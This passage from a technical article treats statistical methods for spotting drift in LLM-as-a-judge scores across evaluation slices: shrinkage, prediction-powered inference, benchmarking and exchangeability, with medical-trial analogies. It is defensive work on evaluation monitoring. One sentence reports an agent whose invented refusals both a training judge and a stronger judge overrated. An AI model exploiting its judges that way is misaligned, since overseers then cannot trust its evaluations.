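With s = 0.05 and P = 40, the cut is 0.05. If m is zero, a direct estimate of 0.15 becomes 0.10 and one of 0.04 becomes zero. An alarm limit of 0.05 on these estimates is the same as a limit of 0.10 on the direct estimates. In the 40-slice example, this limit would catch the drifting slice 84% of the time, with about one false alarm per review instead of six. But the cut grows with the sampling variance. A slice with four anchors has an s of 0.10 and a cut of 0.20, so even a direct estimate of 0.15 would become zero.

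In practice, the analyst chooses P by cross-validation, which favours whatever predicts well on average. Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on their multiple-choice data, with other features included. The method's squared error was on average 0.68 times that of the direct estimates when subgroups were sampled in proportion to their natural sizes, and 0.73 times when each subgroup had 20 questions. Their own composite estimates did better on almost all datasets, but the difference was small enough that they recommend whichever method is easier to implement.

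### Judge scores on outputs that no human has scored

A slice with 16 human-scored outputs may have thousands more that only the judge has scored. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a method for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions. Suppose that n outputs in a slice have both a human score h and a judge score J, and that N others have only a judge score. The PPI estimate of the slice's average human score is

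(mean of J over the N outputs) + (mean of h − J over the n outputs)

The first part is precise but contains the judge's errors, which the second part removes using the human scores. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, and its variance is Var(J)/N + Var(h − J)/n.

If the judge is very poor, this variance can exceed that of the human scores alone. A refinement called power tuning guards against that by choosing how far to rely on the judge:

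(mean of h over the n) + λ·[(mean of J over the N) − (mean of J over the n)]

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge scores, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. The best value is N/(n + N) times the covariance of h and J divided by the variance of J. With this λ and a very large N, the variance of the estimate is Var(h)·(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores.

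PPI estimates the average human score, but a developer monitoring the judge wants the gap between the judge's average and the human average. Subtracting the untuned PPI estimate from the judge's mean over the N outputs cancels that mean and leaves the mean of J − h over the n human-scored outputs. This is the direct estimate of the gap, so the thousands of extra judge scores do not improve it.

Power tuning improves precision somewhat. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the audit example, with 16 human-scored outputs, and that human and judge scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. Tuning then lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.075 to 0.067.

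### Shrinking toward the predictions

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, add a shrinkage step. They first calculate the tuned PPI estimate for each problem, which here would be a slice. They then pull it toward the mean of the machine predictions for that same problem:

w·(tuned PPI estimate) + (1 − w)·(mean prediction), with w = ω/(ω + v)

Here v is the variance of the tuned estimate, and ω is the same for all problems. ω corresponds to A in Fay and Herriot's model, because it reflects how far the true means typically lie from the mean predictions. Li and Ignatiadis choose ω by minimising an unbiased estimate of the average squared error over all problems. Their formula accounts for the use of machine predictions in both the estimate and its target.

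They tested the method on two real datasets. One consisted of star ratings for 200 food products on Amazon, with predictions from the language model BERT, both in its general form and after training on other products' reviews. The other was the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups, with predictions from an image classifier. In each problem they kept 20% of the labels and hid the rest. These are the average squared errors, in thousandths:

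| Estimate | Ratings, general BERT | Ratings, trained BERT | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the labels | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Mean of the predictions | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Tuned PPI | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Tuned PPI with shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

Shrinkage gave the lowest average error whether the predictions were good or poor. Li and Ignatiadis also counted how many individual estimates improved on the simple mean of the labels. For the ratings, 71% improved with the general model and 81% with the trained one. For the galaxies, 67% improved, so although shrinkage more than halved the average error, about a third of the groups got a worse estimate than their own labels would have given.

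In judge monitoring, the available predictions are often the suspect judge's own scores. The target for each slice's average human score is then the judge's average score in that slice. It looks like slice-specific information, but its effect on the gap is simple. Subtract the shrinkage estimate from the judge's average, and the result is

estimated gap = w × (gap from tuned PPI)

The method therefore shrinks every slice's gap toward zero, which amounts to assuming the judge is right unless the human scores show otherwise. Because ω depends on the average over all slices, if the judge is accurate on almost all of them, the method shrinks the gap strongly on every slice, including those where the judge is inaccurate.

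Suppose the judge had no gap in any slice at the reference date and now has a gap of 0.15 in one of 40 slices. The average squared distance between the true means and the judge's means is 0.15²/40 = 0.00056. With a standard error of 0.067, w is 0.11. The target for that slice has moved with the judge's error, so the gap of 0.15 shrinks to 0.017.

None of the published experiments resembles this case, in which a predictor is right in 39 slices and wrong in one. Li and Ignatiadis did include a flawed predictor in their simulation, but it was wrong in nearly all of the 200 problems. The flaw therefore showed up in the average, and the method gave the predictions little weight, about 7% by the formula above. An error in only one of 40 slices would not show up in the average this way.

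If a second judge supplies the predictions instead, the first judge's gap shrinks toward the difference between the two judges' averages in the slice, and that difference grows when only the first has drifted. An older version of the same judge can also supply them, provided that the developer can still run it. If the newer version scores one slice 0.15 higher, the target there is a gap of 0.15, and shrinkage preserves the drift. This fails when the agent produces outputs that both judges overrate, as the training judge and a stronger one both did with invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two judges' averages then match, so the target is again zero.

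### Sharing a correction curve instead of an estimate

Slices can also share information without pulling their estimates together. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use the other tasks to learn how machine scores translate into human ones. Perhaps human raters give about 0.3 to anything that the judge scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and then rise steeply. For each task they fit such a curve, f, to the human-scored items of all the other tasks. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The task's own human scores then correct whatever the curve gets wrong:

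(mean of f(J) over all outputs) + (mean of h − f(J) over the human-scored outputs)

If the curve from the other slices does not fit a drifting slice, the second term removes the resulting bias toward those slices, but the estimate is noisier.

The same correction limits what the slices can usefully share. Suppose the other slices show that the judge is 0.10 too generous, so f(J) = J − 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, which leaves the estimate unchanged. Emmenegger and colleagues prove more generally that once the estimate includes power tuning, no linear adjustment of the scores can reduce its variance in large samples. Tuned PPI depends on the correlation between human and machine scores, and stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change that correlation, so only a nonlinear adjustment can help.

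With the best possible curve, the factor 1 − ρ² in the variance becomes 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance in human scores that the curve explains. In the audit example, ρ² is 0.36. If a curve raised the explained share to 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall from 0.067 to 0.059. The estimate for the drifting slice would still average about 0.15, and it would exceed the limit of 0.05 about 95% of the time. But the estimate for each stable slice would also exceed the limit about 20% of the time, giving about eight false alarms in total. The method usually detects the drift but removes much less noise than shrinkage does.

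Emmenegger and colleagues applied their method to a study of whether language models answer election questions differently depending on what a user says about their race or party. Each of 72 tasks compared one model's answers to 186 questions under two descriptions of the user. GPT-5-mini scored how similar the answers were in meaning for all 186 questions, and human raters did so for 40 questions per task, with five ratings each. Sharing the curve gave narrower confidence intervals than ordinary PPI. They could not check whether the narrower intervals were accurate, because they did not have human scores for every question.

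To check accuracy, they treated GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the predictor. The shared curve gave the lowest errors of the methods compared. With few labels, however, every method's intervals missed the true value too often under power tuning. Power tuning chose λ to fit the same few labels that it then used to measure the remaining error, so it underestimated that error. Fixing λ at 1 improved the intervals and, with a good shared curve, barely affected the errors. A developer with 16 human scores per slice should probably do the same.

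Like the earlier tests, these two studies estimated levels (average ratings, shares and similarity scores), not changes in a judge, but their difference in approach also applies to estimating changes. Li and Ignatiadis accept some bias in each slice to lower the average error, while Emmenegger and colleagues use each slice's own labels to determine its estimate. Emmenegger and colleagues note that the two approaches can be combined, though doing so loses some of the theoretical guarantees.

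### Forcing the slices to agree with the total

Survey agencies often have a national figure that they trust more than any local estimate, and they want the local estimates to add up to it. They call this adjustment benchmarking, which is unrelated to AI benchmarks. In the child poverty data, the weighted average of the states' model-based estimates was 14.76%, while the national survey estimate was 15.9%. When Bhowmick and colleagues forced the two to agree, every state's estimate rose, generally by more in states with higher poverty.

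One standard formula, from Datta and colleagues in 2011, adjusts the estimates after shrinkage. Let q be a slice's share of all outputs and T the trusted total. Each slice's estimate changes by

(T − weighted average of the shrinkage estimates) × q·s² / (sum of q²·s² over all slices)

Slices with larger shares and noisier data absorb more of the difference. The formula does not look at which slice caused it.

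In the earlier example of 40 equal slices, one slice drifts by 0.15 and the shrinkage target is zero. With w at 0.18, the drifting slice's estimate is 0.027 and the others average zero. The weighted average of the estimates is 0.0007, while the true overall drift is 0.00375. Even if the developer knew the true overall drift exactly, benchmarking to it would add only 0.003 to every slice. The drifting slice's estimate would rise to 0.030, and the estimates for the 39 stable slices would average 0.003 instead of zero. If the target is the observed overall mean instead of zero, the estimates already average to that mean, so benchmarking to it changes nothing.

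The formula also gives the proportion of the lost drift that a slice recovers when it is the only one whose estimate is off:

q²·s² for that slice / (sum of q²·s² over all slices)

For 40 equal slices, this share is 1/40. It would be 88% for a slice that made up 30% of all outputs, if the other 39 shared the rest equally and all standard errors were the same. But benchmarking recovers drift that already shows in the overall average. A drift of 0.15 in a slice of that size would move the average by 0.045, which a developer could see without any slice estimates.

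The constraint is more useful against errors that all slices share. Bhowmick and colleagues propose a Bayesian version that builds the constraint into the prior, so that every set of values the prior allows adds up to the total. In simulations with 20 to 100 areas, they left three relevant predictors out of the regression, which biased the estimates as a group. The constraint then lowered the average squared error by 17% to 24% compared with the same model without it. When the regression was correct, the gain was at most 4%. The constraint ties any two slices together only weakly. With 40 equal slices, the prior correlation between their drifts is −1/39, so a single outlying slice shrinks almost as much as it would without the constraint.

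These methods treat the total as free of error, or nearly so, which may be reasonable for a census. But an overall drift estimated from the 40-slice example's own anchors has a standard error of 0.0079, more than twice the 0.003 that benchmarking would distribute. A wrong total can distort the estimates more. Suppose ten languages have a drift of 0.12 and the true overall drift is 0.03, but the developer assumes the overall average has not moved and sets T to zero. With equal slices and equal standard errors, benchmarking lowers every estimate by 0.03. The ten drifting slices drop from 0.12 to 0.09, and the other 30 appear to have become stricter although they have not changed.

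## Exchangeability and when slices should not share information

All the shrinkage estimates described so far assume that the slices are exchangeable. This means that before looking at the data, the developer has no reason to expect more drift in one slice than in another, except for differences explained by features already in the regression. If this assumption is wrong, the other slices can pull an estimate away from the truth, and collecting more data from those slices will not correct the error.

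### What exchangeability means

Let θ₁, …, θₖ be the true drifts of k slices. They are exchangeable if reordering the slices does not change their joint prior distribution. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) explain that for patient subgroups in clinical trials, exchangeability means that before the data arrive, a subgroup's label gives no hint whether its effect will be large or small.

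Exchangeable drifts are usually not independent. In the normal model, they are independent only given μ and τ. Since μ is unknown, high drift in many slices raises the drift that a developer should expect in the rest. If the prior standard deviation of μ is ν, any two drifts have a correlation of ν²/(ν² + τ²), which is 0.5 when ν and τ are equal. De Finetti's theorem supports this form of model. If the slices could be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence, their drifts behave like independent draws from a common but uncertain distribution, which need not be normal.

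Exchangeable drifts need not be similar. Suppose a developer knows that exactly one of 40 slices has drifted by 0.15, but not which one. Each slice is equally likely to be the one that drifted, so the drifts are exchangeable even though one is very different from the rest. The model pulls an extreme slice's estimate strongly toward the mean because it assumes the drifts are normally distributed, not because it assumes they are exchangeable.

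Exchangeability depends on what the developer knows about the slices. If the developer learns that the new judge was trained on less Swahili text, the Swahili slice is no longer exchangeable with the others, even though no score has changed. If the developer includes that fact as a feature in a regression, they need only the weaker assumption that the parts of the drifts not explained by the features are exchangeable.

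### Three premises behind pooling

The argument for shrinking every slice toward one mean has three premises:

- The slices form one family, in which the same kinds of cause could move any member.
- Nothing the developer knows marks out one slice as more likely to drift.
- The number of anchors in a slice is unrelated to its drift.

Whether slices form one family is partly a matter of judgement. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats coding and law as independent domains and pools only the subdomains within each. It separates them because coding depends on formal reasoning and law on interpreting texts, so a model's failure rate in one need not indicate its failure rate in the other. This reasoning is weaker for judge drift, because one update to a judge can shift its scores in both domains.

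Splitting the slices into families also leaves less data for estimating τ². The standard deviation of the observed variance due to chance was 0.00057 with 40 slices, but it rises to 0.0018 in a family of five. A true τ of 0.04 adds 0.0016 to the variance, which is easy to miss in a small family.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes one slice from the others is often false. A developer may have rewritten the judge's instructions for medical requests, or trained the agent mostly on coding. A slice may have been included only because users complained about it, which is already evidence that it differs. For clinical trials, Wolbers and colleagues allow the analyst to leave a biomarker's subgroups unshrunk if the biomarker is directly linked to the drug's target. A developer can do the same for a slice that a recent change was likely to affect, but the estimate will be noisier.

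### Levels and changes need separate variances

Slices can resemble each other in how generously the judge scores them and still differ in how that generosity changes. Suppose a developer audits each slice at two dates. Let a be the slice's average gap at the reference date, d its drift, and y₀ and y₁ the average gaps in the two audits:

y₀ = a + e₀

y₁ = a + d + e₁

a ~ N(α, τₐ²), d ~ N(μ, τ_d²)

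The sampling errors e₀ and e₁ each have variance s², and all four random terms are independent. The audits at the reference date give information about τₐ but none about τ_d. For example, a judge could be 0.10 too generous in almost every slice for a year, and then an update could change its scores only in Swahili.

The best estimate of the drift takes two steps. The first estimates the starting level:

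â = wₐ·y₀ + (1 − wₐ)·α, with wₐ = τₐ²/(τₐ² + s²)

The second compares the new audit with that level:

estimated drift = w_d·(y₁ − â) + (1 − w_d)·μ, with w_d = τ_d²/(τ_d² + s² + wₐ·s²)

Similar levels help because they make wₐ small, so the baseline adds little noise. In the earlier example with 72 outputs per audit, simple subtraction has a standard error of 0.05. If τₐ is 0.01, using â instead lowers the standard error to 0.037. But how much the drift shrinks depends on τ_d. If μ is zero and τ_d is 0.05, w_d is 0.65, and an apparent drift of 0.15 shrinks to 0.098. An analyst who assumes that drifts vary as little as the levels did, and sets τ_d to 0.01, gets an estimate of 0.010.

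A worse version of this error is easy to make in regression software. A model with an effect for each slice and an effect for the date, but no interaction between them, lets the levels differ but forces every slice to have the same drift. In the 40-slice example, it would assign the drifting slice a drift of about 0.004, the overall average. The output may still be labeled "partial pooling", although that would be true only of the levels.

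Trial statisticians make the same distinction. In Wolbers and colleagues' models, prognostic terms describe how patients in a subgroup fare under either treatment, and predictive terms describe how much the treatment effect differs there. If the date replaces the treatment, prognostic terms correspond to level and predictive terms to drift. Wolbers and colleagues assume exchangeability within each set of terms but not across the two, because medicine has identified many factors that predict outcomes and few that predict who will benefit from a drug. They usually shrink only the predictive terms. With anchors, the problem largely disappears if the developer models the differences d(i) directly, because the subtraction removes a.

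### Small hospitals and Medicare's ratings

Partial pooling shrinks the estimates for small slices most, which is harmful if small slices tend to have large drift. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, had this problem on its Hospital Compare website, which reported the share of each hospital's heart-attack patients who died within 30 days. It estimated these shares with a multilevel logistic regression that adjusted for patients' age and medical history and assumed that all hospital effects came from a single normal distribution.

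Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, tested the model on 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. They concluded that it understated how much worse hospitals that treated few heart attacks typically performed. A hospital with little data received an estimate close to the national average because the model was built on the assumption that such a hospital was average, and a single small hospital had too little data to show otherwise.

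The data for small hospitals as a group could. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, analysed 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals, half of which had fewer than about 80 patients in the data. Under Medicare's model, the estimated hospital effects showed no relation to the number of patients, or volume. The model attributed the higher death rates at small hospitals almost entirely to sicker patients. When George and colleagues let the shrinkage target depend on volume,

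target = γ₀ + γ₁·ln(volume + 1)

the estimate of γ₁ was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. For a patient with a 15% risk of death at a typical hospital with 1,000 cases over three years, this implies a risk of about 22% at a typical hospital with ten. The revised model also gave much better predictions for six months of later data.

A more flexible version let the variance between hospitals depend on volume too. That variance was about three times as large among the smallest hospitals as among those with 1,000 cases. A model with one τ² for all slices can therefore shrink small slices toward the wrong target and give their own data too little weight.

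Other research supports the link between volume and mortality. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, found lower mortality at higher-volume hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, though mortality stopped falling above a certain volume. Rosenberg, Kellar and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States*, reported that mortality fell with volume on every inpatient measure they studied, but they still used the original approach of shrinking low-volume hospitals toward the mean.

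Adding volume to the target pulls a good small hospital's estimate toward a worse target. This matters for a public rating, and Silber and colleagues warn that such models need careful reporting. Low volume can also be a sign of inadequate adjustment for patients' risks, as Liang, Jiang and Zhang (2023) note in *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates*. Poor results might also reduce a hospital's volume, so George and colleagues used the number of beds in 2008, before the deaths they studied, and still found a strong association. They do not claim that low volume causes deaths, but volume can improve predictions without being a cause. Glance and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, report that a white paper commissioned by Medicare's administrators and the presidents of statistical societies advised considering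 such targets.

Evaluation slices could easily show the same pattern. When a language has little written text, the judge has less to learn from and the developer has fewer people to score outputs. Suppose ten slices have 4 anchors each and a drift of 0.10, while 30 slices have 64 anchors each and no drift. The true τ is 0.043. Even if the developer knows this value, the large slices dominate the estimated mean, which is 0.007, and the small slices have a w of only 0.16. The average estimate for the small slices is therefore 0.021, well below the alarm limit of 0.05.

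The check that revealed the error in Medicare's model also works here. The direct estimates for the ten small slices average 0.10, with a standard error of 0.032, so the shrinkage estimates are too low as a group. A developer can make this comparison for any group chosen before looking at the drift data, such as small slices, newly added languages or long outputs. It will not catch a single drifting slice, which has too few anchors to show that the model is wrong, just as one small hospital had too few patients.

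### Tumour types that do not respond

A basket trial tests one cancer drug on several tumour types that share a mutation. Each type, or basket, may have only 10 or 20 patients, which makes pooling attractive, but tumours with the same mutation can respond differently. For example, vemurafenib shrinks many melanomas with a particular mutation in the BRAF gene but does little on its own against colorectal cancers with the same mutation.

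Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2016) proposed a model for this situation in *Robust Exchangeability Designs for Early Phase Clinical Trials with Multiple Strata*. Each basket's effect θ has two possible sources:

with probability p: θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

with probability 1 − p: θ ~ N(m, v²)

In the first case, the basket is exchangeable with the others, and the trial data inform μ and τ. In the second, it is not exchangeable with them, and the analyst fixes m and v in advance. The analyst also chooses p, often 0.5, and can give each basket its own value. Bayes' rule then updates the probability that the basket is exchangeable, based on how well each distribution predicts the basket's result. The final estimate is the average of the two shrinkage estimates, weighted by the updated probabilities.

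The model needs enough data in the basket itself. Apply it to a slice with a direct estimate of 0.15, taking μ and m as 0, τ as 0.02 and v as 0.15:

| Anchors | Prior probability of exchangeability | Updated probability | Estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.017 |

Data from 16 anchors substantially change the analyst's starting view, but data from four barely change it. With four anchors, whether the slice exceeds the alarm limit of 0.05 depends on the choice of p.

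*Borrowing Information across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* (Freidlin and Korn, 2013) questioned borrowing in small trials. Hierarchical models are meant to use the results to determine whether the groups are alike enough to pool. In the paper's simulations, trials of this size did not contain enough information for that, and the hierarchical approach did not work well. Freidlin and Korn thought simple pooling could be useful where there was a strong scientific reason to expect the same effect in every group.

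Part of the difficulty is that τ² is hard to estimate from few groups. Suppose the true differences among five groups are as large as the sampling error, so that τ equals s and w should be 0.5. The estimate of τ² is still zero in 26% of trials, which results in complete pooling. With 40 groups, this happens in about 0.4% of trials. A developer with 40 slices can therefore estimate the typical spread more reliably, but deciding whether one particular slice is exceptional still depends mostly on that slice's own anchors.

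Wolbers and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients with 25 subgroups to measure how shrinkage affects the estimate for an exceptional subgroup. The drug worked everywhere except in one subgroup containing 30% of the patients, where the true hazard ratio (the rate of disease progression or death with the drug relative to the control) was 1. On average, the shrinkage estimates for that subgroup implied that the drug reduced this rate by 9% to 21%, depending on the model and prior. Their typical error was larger than that of the direct estimate.

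Yet shrinkage identified the subgroup more often, giving it the worst estimated effect in 63% to 67% of simulations, compared with 51% without shrinkage. Direct estimates did worse because smaller subgroups more often produced extreme values by chance. Shrinkage can thus improve a ranking while making the worst case look less serious. An alarm with a fixed limit depends on the size of the estimate, so it would not get the full benefit of the better ranking. A rare slice would also shrink more, because it is far smaller than this subgroup, which had 30% of the patients.

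The choice of prior can change the direction of an estimated effect. In GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial with an overall hazard ratio of 0.66, the low-risk subgroup had only 40 events and a direct estimate of 1.17, which suggests harm. Shrinkage estimates for this subgroup ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, all suggesting benefit. The direct estimate's 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so the data were compatible with either benefit or harm.

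### Overlapping slices

A request for legal advice in Swahili belongs to both the Swahili slice and the legal slice. If two slices with 16 anchors each have four in common, their sampling errors have a correlation of about 0.25, but the simple normal model assumes these errors are independent. Overlap can also make drift in one slice show up in another. If half the legal anchors are in Swahili and only Swahili has drifted, by 0.15, the legal slice shows a drift of 0.075.

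Wolbers and colleagues compare two ways to handle overlap. A one-way model fits each attribute separately, so languages share information only with other languages. A global model includes all attributes at once and treats every level of every attribute as exchangeable. This is a much stronger assumption, since it groups characteristics as different as sex and region, but it lets the model estimate the spread from 10 to 30 effects instead of two to five.

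In their simulations, the better choice depended on how much the subgroups differed. When the drug worked equally well everywhere, global models had a typical error 57% to 59% as large as that of the direct estimates, compared with 60% to 75% for one-way models. When effects varied most, the range was 89% to 92% for global models and 87% to 89% for one-way models. The global models also had somewhat more bias, and their intervals missed the true effect more often. For finding drift in a few slices, these results slightly favour one-way models, provided that drift in one attribute does not show up in the estimates for another.

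A model that includes every attribute can still misplace drift that affects only one combination of them. Suppose there are ten languages and four topics, with equal numbers of anchors in all 40 combinations, and only Swahili legal advice drifts, by 0.15. A model that adds a language effect to a topic effect, fitted without shrinkage, predicts a drift of 0.049 for that combination. It also predicts 0.034 for Swahili requests on the other topics, which have not drifted. A separate term for each combination, with its own variance, would let the model place the drift correctly.

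Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use such interaction terms to study how the ranking of AI agents depends on the software around the underlying model. They warn that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for comparisons that the data contain no information about. If all the Swahili anchors are legal questions and no other language has legal anchors, the data cannot separate a language effect from a topic effect. With equal prior variances, the model splits the drift evenly between the two. This even split comes from the prior, although it looks like a finding about Swahili and a finding about law. A table of anchor counts for each combination of language and topic would reveal the problem before anyone fits a model.

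### Groups found by clustering prompts

Some developers have no labelled slices and let software group the prompts. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray convert prompts into embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then cluster the embeddings and fit a hierarchical model to the clusters. On benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts, their method reduced the average absolute error by 4% to 73%.

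Part of the benefit comes from not treating similar prompts as independent evidence. Suppose 16 anchors form four clusters of four, and changes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their mean is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent anchors. The 16 anchors carry as much information as 6.4 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.079 instead of 0.05. With τ at 0.05, the correct w is 0.29, but an analyst who ignores the clusters would use 0.50.

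Clusters of prompts are less certain to be good groups for sharing drift. The judge scores outputs, and its errors may depend on length, tone or format, which the prompt does not determine. Two prompts about contract law can be close in the embedding even if one receives a short answer and the other a long one. If the judge has become more lenient only toward long answers, a cluster of legal prompts mixes drifting items with stable ones. Clustering the outputs might help, but the groups would change as the agent changes.

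A developer should also avoid grouping slices by their drift estimates. If none of 40 slices has drifted and each standard error is 0.05, splitting them at the median estimate gives two groups whose estimates average about 0.04 and −0.04. Shrinking each group toward its own average would preserve that difference, although it is entirely noise. Llewellyn and Gray's grouping by prompt avoids this problem because the groups don't depend on the estimates.

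### A judge correction fitted on other data

Slices can also share a correction for the judge's errors. With a pass/fail judge, the developer needs two error rates from human-scored data. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If the judge passes a share P of all outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the share that is truly good is

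(P + q₀ − 1)/J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Estimating q₀ and q₁ once, from all slices together, saves a great deal of human scoring. But suppose that one slice has different rates, q₀′ and q₁′, and that a share g of its outputs is good. The shared correction then has a bias of

[g·(q₁′ − q₁) − (1 − g)·(q₀′ − q₀)]/J

The division by J magnifies the difference between the slice and the pooled data, and the magnification is worst for a poor judge.

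This bias can conceal drift or reverse its sign. Suppose the pooled q₁ is 0.9, the pooled q₀ is 0.8, and half of a slice's outputs are good. The judge at first passes 55% of the outputs, so its gap is 0.05. It then becomes more lenient in this slice alone and passes 40% of the bad outputs instead of 20%. Its pass rate rises to 65% and its gap to 0.15, so the true drift is 0.10. But with the old shared correction, a 65% pass rate gives an estimate of 64.3% good outputs. The gap appears to have fallen from 0.05 to 0.007, as if the judge had become stricter and the agent had improved.

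Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, comparing two models instead of two slices. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 0.048. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma 3 (J = 0.09) than Qwen 2.5 (J = 0.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 0.127. A shared correction increased that gap to 0.330, with a 95% interval from 0.194 to 0.493, so the whole interval favoured the wrong model.

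Separate corrections removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528. Tuned PPI, fitted to each model's own human labels, gave a difference of +0.149, which had the right sign but was three times too large. Its interval still excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group and checking whether the values differ. Finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that the groups can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089 when the two models were practically equal. The check is even weaker in small slices. With eight good and eight bad outputs and the pooled rates above, the standard error of J is 0.18, so the loss of 0.20 in the example would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

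The shared curve of Emmenegger and colleagues is safer because their estimate also uses each slice's own human scores. A developer who can collect only 16 human scores in a slice can use them in this kind of estimate and accept a wider interval, instead of using them to test whether the pooled error rates apply.

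## How shrinkage hides the one slice that is drifting

Partial pooling can hide a drifting slice even when the slices are exchangeable, have equal numbers of anchors and share a suitable target. The spread among all the slices determines how much weight each slice's own data get, and a single drifting slice adds little to that spread. Shrinkage can therefore remove most of the drift from that slice's estimate, and the amount can be calculated from the formulas for τ² and w.

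### The data weight when one slice drifts

Suppose there are G slices and every direct estimate has the standard error s. One slice has drifted by k standard errors, so its true drift is ks, and the others have not drifted at all. The mean true drift is ks/G, and the squared distances from that mean add up to

(ks)² · (1 − 1/G)

Dividing by G − 1 gives the variance of the true drifts, k²s²/G, which is also the average value of V − s², the estimate of τ². With this value, the data weight τ²/(τ² + s²) becomes

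w = k²/(k² + G)

The slice's own data get half the weight only if k reaches √G. With 40 slices, that takes a drift of 6.3 standard errors, or 0.32 in the running example. With 100 slices, it takes 10 standard errors, or 0.50, which is half the scoring scale.

If the target is the observed overall mean, which averages ks/G, the shrinkage estimate for the drifting slice comes to

true drift × (k² + 1)/(k² + G)

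For a drift of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.05, k is 3, and the results are:

| Slices | Data weight | Estimated drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.052 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.014 |

The drifting slice has the same 16 anchors and the same direct estimate in every row. Its shrunken estimate just exceeds the alarm limit of 0.05 with 20 slices, but not with 40. A developer who adds more stable languages to the monitoring therefore makes the existing drift harder to see.

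More anchors help, because k² grows in proportion to their number. For the estimate to reach 0.05, each of the 40 slices would need 33 anchors instead of 16. For w to reach one half, each would need 71, or about 2,800 in total. The number needed per slice is proportional to G, so the total is proportional to G². With 80 slices, the total would be about 11,400.

A drifting slice is also easier to see if others drift with it. If several of the 40 slices drift by 0.15, each of them receives this estimate:

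| Drifting slices | Estimated drift in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.109 |

Ten drifting slices would move the overall average by 0.0375, almost five standard errors, so a developer could detect the drift from the average alone. Shrinkage works worst when only one slice drifts, and the effect on the average is then also too small to detect.

Efron and Morris pointed out in 1971 that the usual Bayes estimate of a normal mean has a large expected squared error if the true value lies far from the prior mean. In the 40-slice example, with w fixed at 0.18, that error is 5.8 squared standard errors for the drifting slice, compared with 1 for its direct estimate. For each of the 39 stable slices, it is 0.06. Shrinkage reduces the total across all slices from 40 to 8.2, but about 70% of the remaining error comes from the drifting slice.

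A fully Bayesian analysis does not necessarily solve this. When George and colleagues refitted Medicare's hospital model in a fully Bayesian form, the hospital effects had a correlation of 0.9994 with those from the standard software, and the small hospitals still looked average. Data from over 4,000 hospitals already determined the variance between hospitals well, so averaging over its uncertainty changed little. With 40 slices the two analyses can differ more, but the fully Bayesian one still assumes that drifts are normally distributed.

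### Equal slices keep their order

When all slices have the same standard error, they also have the same w and target. Shrinkage then moves every estimate closer to the mean without changing their order. If the drifting slice had the largest direct estimate, it also has the largest shrinkage estimate, so a developer who always inspects the top slice will still find it.

A fixed alarm limit works differently. The estimate for the drifting slice reaches 0.05, or one standard error, when

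k·(k² + 1)/(k² + 40) = 1

The solution is k ≈ 3.7, which corresponds to a true drift of 0.18. Without shrinkage, a true drift of 0.05 would bring the average direct estimate to the limit. Shrinkage has raised the effective limit from one standard error to 3.7, although the limit in the monitoring plan is still 0.05.

The effective limit would be even higher if the developer took τ² from earlier reviews and kept it at 0.00056. The weight on the slice's data would then stay at 0.18 however large the drift became, and the direct estimate would have to reach 0.26, or 5.1 standard errors. In the first calculation, a larger drift also raises the estimate of τ², which gives the slice's data more weight.

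### Unequal slices can change places

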